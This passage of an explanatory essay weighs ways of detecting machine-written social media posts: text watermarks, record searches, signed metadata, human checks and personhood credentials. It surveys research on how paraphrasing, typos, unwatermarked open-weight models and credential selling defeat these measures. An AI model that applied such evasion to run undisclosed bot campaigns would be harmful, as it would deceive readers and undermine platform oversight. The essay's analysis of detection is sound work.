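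Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. It compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million live responses and found no difference in users' ratings. Google DeepMind also released the method as free software, which developers can use to mark and detect text from their own models (Hugging Face, *Introducing SynthID Text*). The software can't detect Gemini's watermark without Google's key, and Nemecek and colleagues found no public tool for testing either company's deployed system.

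### Models outside the provider's control

Some watermarks are added by the software that picks a model's words. An operator who downloads an open-weight model controls that software and can use a version that adds no watermark.

Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the watermark in the model itself. Their method applies to mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4, which contain separate parts called experts. They secretly chose three experts and trained them to favour a random quarter of the vocabulary. To check a text, the model's owner runs it through a copy of the model, finds where those experts are active, and counts how often a favoured word follows.

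Across eight models, the method caught 92.5% of texts of 300 tokens at a 1% false-positive rate. It still caught 60 to 66% after 1,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. The method raised perplexity by 14% and lowered average accuracy on standard tests by 0.4 percentage points. It was designed for stolen models, but a company could mark an open-weight model the same way before releasing it, as long as it never released the unmarked version. Operators could still use the many unmarked models that are already public, and 300 tokens is far longer than a tweet.

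### Rewriting and editing

Rewriting removes most of a watermark, even from long texts. Chen and colleagues altered 250-token texts watermarked with SynthID-Text and set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts.

| Alteration | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Random replacement of some tokens | 81% |
| Translation into another language and back | 52% |
| Rewording by a GPT model | 13% |
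| Rewording by DIPPER, a paraphrasing model | 9% |

Small edits can weaken a watermark disproportionately, because each token's score depends on the tokens before it. If the key uses the previous four tokens, changing one token spoils its own score and those of the next four. In a separate test by Liang and colleagues, adding typos cut detection of SynthID-Text from almost 100% to 32% at a 1% false-positive rate, so an operator who adds typos to make posts look human would also weaken the watermark. Rewording a post with an open-weight model that adds no watermark costs almost nothing and removes even more of the original watermark.

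The opposite problem arises when a person writes a post and a model edits it. Anthropic says its watermark applies only to the words Claude chooses, so a light proofread leaves almost no trace. After heavier editing, the detector can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it reworked. Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. Someone who writes a complaint in Polish and posts Claude's English translation could therefore get the same detector result as a bot, although EU law doesn't require a mark on translations. A detected watermark is good evidence that a model chose many of the words, but it reveals little about whose opinion they express.

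Each company's watermark has its own key, so someone with a suspicious post would have to check it with every provider. Together, the detectors would wrongly flag more human posts than any one of them, as Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 detectors did. Setting a stricter threshold for each detector would avoid this, but they would then catch fewer watermarked short posts. If none of them finds a watermark, the post may still come from an unmarked model.

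### Claims that outsiders can't check

Many users objected to Claude's watermark. Some feared that it would make the writing worse or secretly identify them, and others called it useless because anyone could remove it. Within a week, a tool whose maker claimed it would remove the watermark had more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub, although there was no published evidence that it worked.

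Nemecek and colleagues sort these claims by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can check Anthropic's statement that the text contains no hidden characters, and people who looked found none. It is harder to test whether the watermark affects Claude's quality, because nobody outside the company has matching answers with and without it. Results on open-weight models make a large effect unlikely but can't rule it out, since Anthropic hasn't disclosed the watermark's settings.

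Anthropic's assurance that the watermark can't identify users is the hardest to verify. A company could give each customer a different key and find the source of a text by trying the keys one by one, and the text would look the same as if all customers shared one key. There is no evidence that Anthropic or Google does this. Outsiders would need an independent audit of the keys to rule it out, and no accredited body exists to run one.

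Nemecek and colleagues want companies to publish matched outputs and settings, let accredited auditors inspect the keys, agree on a common test and make their detectors work together. They also want detectors to report a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Most of this seems reasonable, and some of it would be cheap. But if anyone could use a scoring detector, an operator could keep rewording a post until its score fell below the threshold. Giving scores only to approved researchers would avoid most of this risk, but ordinary readers would then depend on those researchers.

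### Searching the provider's records

A company that stores its model's output can search it for a match when someone submits a suspicious post. The European Commission lists logging and fingerprints, which are short codes computed from content, among the techniques providers may use. An exact search is simple but fails if one word has changed. A search by meaning, like the one that found reworded Telegram campaigns, can also find paraphrases.

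In 2023, Krishna, Song and colleagues, who built the DIPPER paraphraser, proposed detecting paraphrased AI text by searching a database of machine-written texts. With 15 million texts in the database, the search correctly matched 80 to 97% of paraphrased ones and wrongly matched 1% of human texts. Paraphrasing nearly erases a watermark, but it weakened this method much less.

Real providers would have to search far larger collections, which would produce more chance matches. If a person's short reply had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any particular stored text, a search of 15 million texts would produce a false match for about 1.5% of human replies. A search of ten billion would produce about ten false matches for each reply. Common replies such as "so sorry for your loss" would match very often, so the method works best for distinctive posts.

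If a provider's records include the user's request, the provider can see whether the user supplied the words and asked only for a spelling check, which a watermark can't show. It can also see whether one customer requested 500 replies about the same vote, which is useful evidence of a campaign.

The main objection to the method is that both uses depend on storing private conversations. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems, and a permanent archive would attract hackers and government demands. Anyone allowed to search it could also learn whether an acquaintance had used a chatbot to write a personal letter. The EU guidelines tell providers not to process information about a text's creator for marking and detection, and to delete other personal data once it has served that purpose. Companies could store fingerprints instead of full texts and delete them after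 some months, but a fingerprint alone can't show who supplied the words. Like watermarks, the method misses text from models that operators run themselves.

### Signed metadata

Signed metadata is a tamper-evident note attached to a file. The AI company computes a short code from the file's contents, writes a statement such as "made with Claude", and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the file, the code no longer matches. Claude attaches these notes to supported files, such as images, using an industry standard called C2PA. Anthropic offers a free public tool for checking them.

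This evidence is much stronger than a statistical pattern because a forger would need the private key, but it is also much easier to lose. Re-saving the file, converting it to another format or taking a screenshot can remove the note. Copying a chatbot's reply into a comment box transfers only the text, so there is no file to carry a signature. The code of practice combines signed metadata with other marks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), but for posts the metadata can only help with attached images and other files.

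A platform can also record whether a post came from its app or from a program connected to its servers. This can identify openly automated accounts, but an AI agent can operate the ordinary app or website as a person would.

### Checking that an account has a person behind it

Platforms can also ask for evidence that a person is posting, instead of judging the text. Reddit introduced such checks in 2026. A platform might ask a user to solve a puzzle, confirm a phone number, unlock a device with a fingerprint or show an identity document. A fingerprint on a phone shows that someone was holding it at that moment, but the same person could do this for many accounts. An identity document can show that two accounts belong to the same person, but it also reveals who that person is.

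Such checks make false positives less serious. In the earlier example, where 0.5% of a million posts were machine-written, a detector wrongly flagged 9,950 human posts. A ban for every flag would make the system unusable, but a request to touch a fingerprint sensor would take most of the wrongly flagged people a few seconds. A platform can therefore use weak evidence, such as regular posting times or a machine-like style, to decide whom to check.

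A simple check won't stop a determined operator. If it takes 30 seconds, one person can pass it for 500 accounts in a little over four hours and then hand the accounts to a language model. Repeating the check takes the operator more time but also annoys genuine users.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential limits how many accounts one person can verify. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, confirms that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. The holder can then prove to websites that the credential is valid without revealing their name.

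One way to build this starts with a secret number on the person's phone, which the issuer certifies without seeing it. When the person joins a site, the phone computes:

site code = scrambling function(secret number, site name)

It sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the code comes from a certified secret without revealing the secret or whose it is. A person always gets the same code on a given site, so the site can refuse them a second account. Different sites receive unrelated codes, so they can't use the codes to link the person's accounts. An operator who wants 500 accounts on one site needs credentials from 500 people.

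The first privacy objection concerns enrolment, because the issuer has to confirm that each person is real and hasn't enrolled before. World, co-founded by Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises, and Spain's data-protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data there temporarily in March 2024. Supporters point out that in a well-built system the sensitive check happens only once and the issuer doesn't learn which sites a person visits. But the enrolment data could still be stolen, and nobody can replace a stolen iris pattern. Governments that already hold identity records could issue credentials without collecting new biometric data, though some people would trust a government even less.

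Critics also worry that sites everywhere will demand credentials, which would threaten anonymous speech. The cryptography protects anonymity better than an identity document does, but people can still reveal themselves through what they write, as when Desai and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote some Reddit comments. A ban could also be permanent, because the site would recognise the same code on every new account a person opened. Sites could reduce both harms by making the credential optional, perhaps giving unverified accounts less reach, and by letting bans expire.

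Some people lack the documents or smartphone needed to get a credential, and a single issuer could exclude its critics. Having several issuers reduces both problems but weakens the limit on accounts per person. With ten independent issuers, one person could hold ten credentials, so an operator would need only 50 people for 500 accounts. Finding 50 people is still much harder than running 500 accounts alone.

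People can also sell or lend their credentials. Issuers can make credentials expire, and sites can occasionally ask holders to confirm that they still have the phone, but neither step stops someone who is paid to help. Even an honest holder can paste chatbot replies, so a credential is evidence of who controls an account, not who wrote its posts. Credentials work best against campaigns that use fake accounts to inflate their number of supporters.
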